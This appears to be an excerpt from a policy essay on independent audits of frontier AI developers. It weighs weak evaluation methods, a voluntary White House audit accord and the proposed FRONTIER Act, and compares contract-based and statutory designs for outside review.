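Independence is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing better to measure with. If the best available checks catch only half of dangerous models, an honest company and an honest reviewer will both be left with the same doubt after a model passes. Several observers think AI review is close to this position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a blueprint from OpenAI rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with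 frontier AI development?*

On this view, money would do more good if spent on research into methods than on audits, as it did in weather forecasting. Weak audits could do harm by giving false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. That could happen, for example, if a company could use a shallow audit as a defence in court.

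Even a perfectly independent reviewer could approve a dangerous model if nobody can measure its risks. But METR needed no new science to find several of Anthropic's mistakes, such as the one-sided follow-up to its staff survey. An independent reviewer can also say how weak the tests are, which a company has less reason to stress.

A system of outside review can also support work on better methods. Reviewers who must repeat tests will discover which ones give inconsistent results, and a levy could pay for research as well as audits. Where no good test exists, the reviewer should report a wide range of possible risks instead of approving the company's single description. Someone must then decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, which is a political choice rather than a technical one.

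### A design for now and one that needs a law

The modest design could build on the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies committed to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, but the companies could write stricter terms into the auditors' contracts.

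| Design choice | Possible now by contract | FRONTIER Act as introduced | What a stronger law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Companies pay into a shared fund, and an outside panel picks the auditor | Company retains a licensed verifier | A public body assigns verifiers and collects a levy |
| Access | Unredacted evidence on company premises | Legal right, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusal | Protection for whistleblowers |
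| Separate estimate | Auditor files it first | Not required | A duty to publish it, with scored claims |
| Repeat tests | A second team repeats a random sample | Government can order them | A fixed share every year |
| Publication | Company gives up its veto | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | A register of reviews in progress |
| Delay | Company promises to wait for the report | Emergency orders for imminent risk | A short delay when evidence is inadequate |
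| Liability | Little beyond existing law | Fines for knowingly false statements; verifiers mostly immune | Penalties for careless verifiers and for false alarms |

The contract version would cost each company perhaps a few million dollars a year and could start within months. It should improve the measurements and expose some bias. But a company under pressure could refuse to renew the contract, and the companies with the worst risks might never sign one. Banks understated their risks most when capital was scarce, so a voluntary arrangement could fail when an honest estimate would cost the company the most money.

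A law would prevent developers from leaving a review scheme, but it could also make poor rules hard to change. King notes that the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules apply only to developers that pass both revenue and spending thresholds, so they would not cover a research company that spent $10 billion but sold nothing. Three states have already laid the foundation for outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act would override laws in California, New York and Illinois. A weak federal system could therefore replace stronger state ones.

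OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and two House committees are responsible for it. Even if it became law in January 2027, the government would have about six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. They might not have to hire one until mid-2028, and until then most outside review in the United States would depend on contracts.
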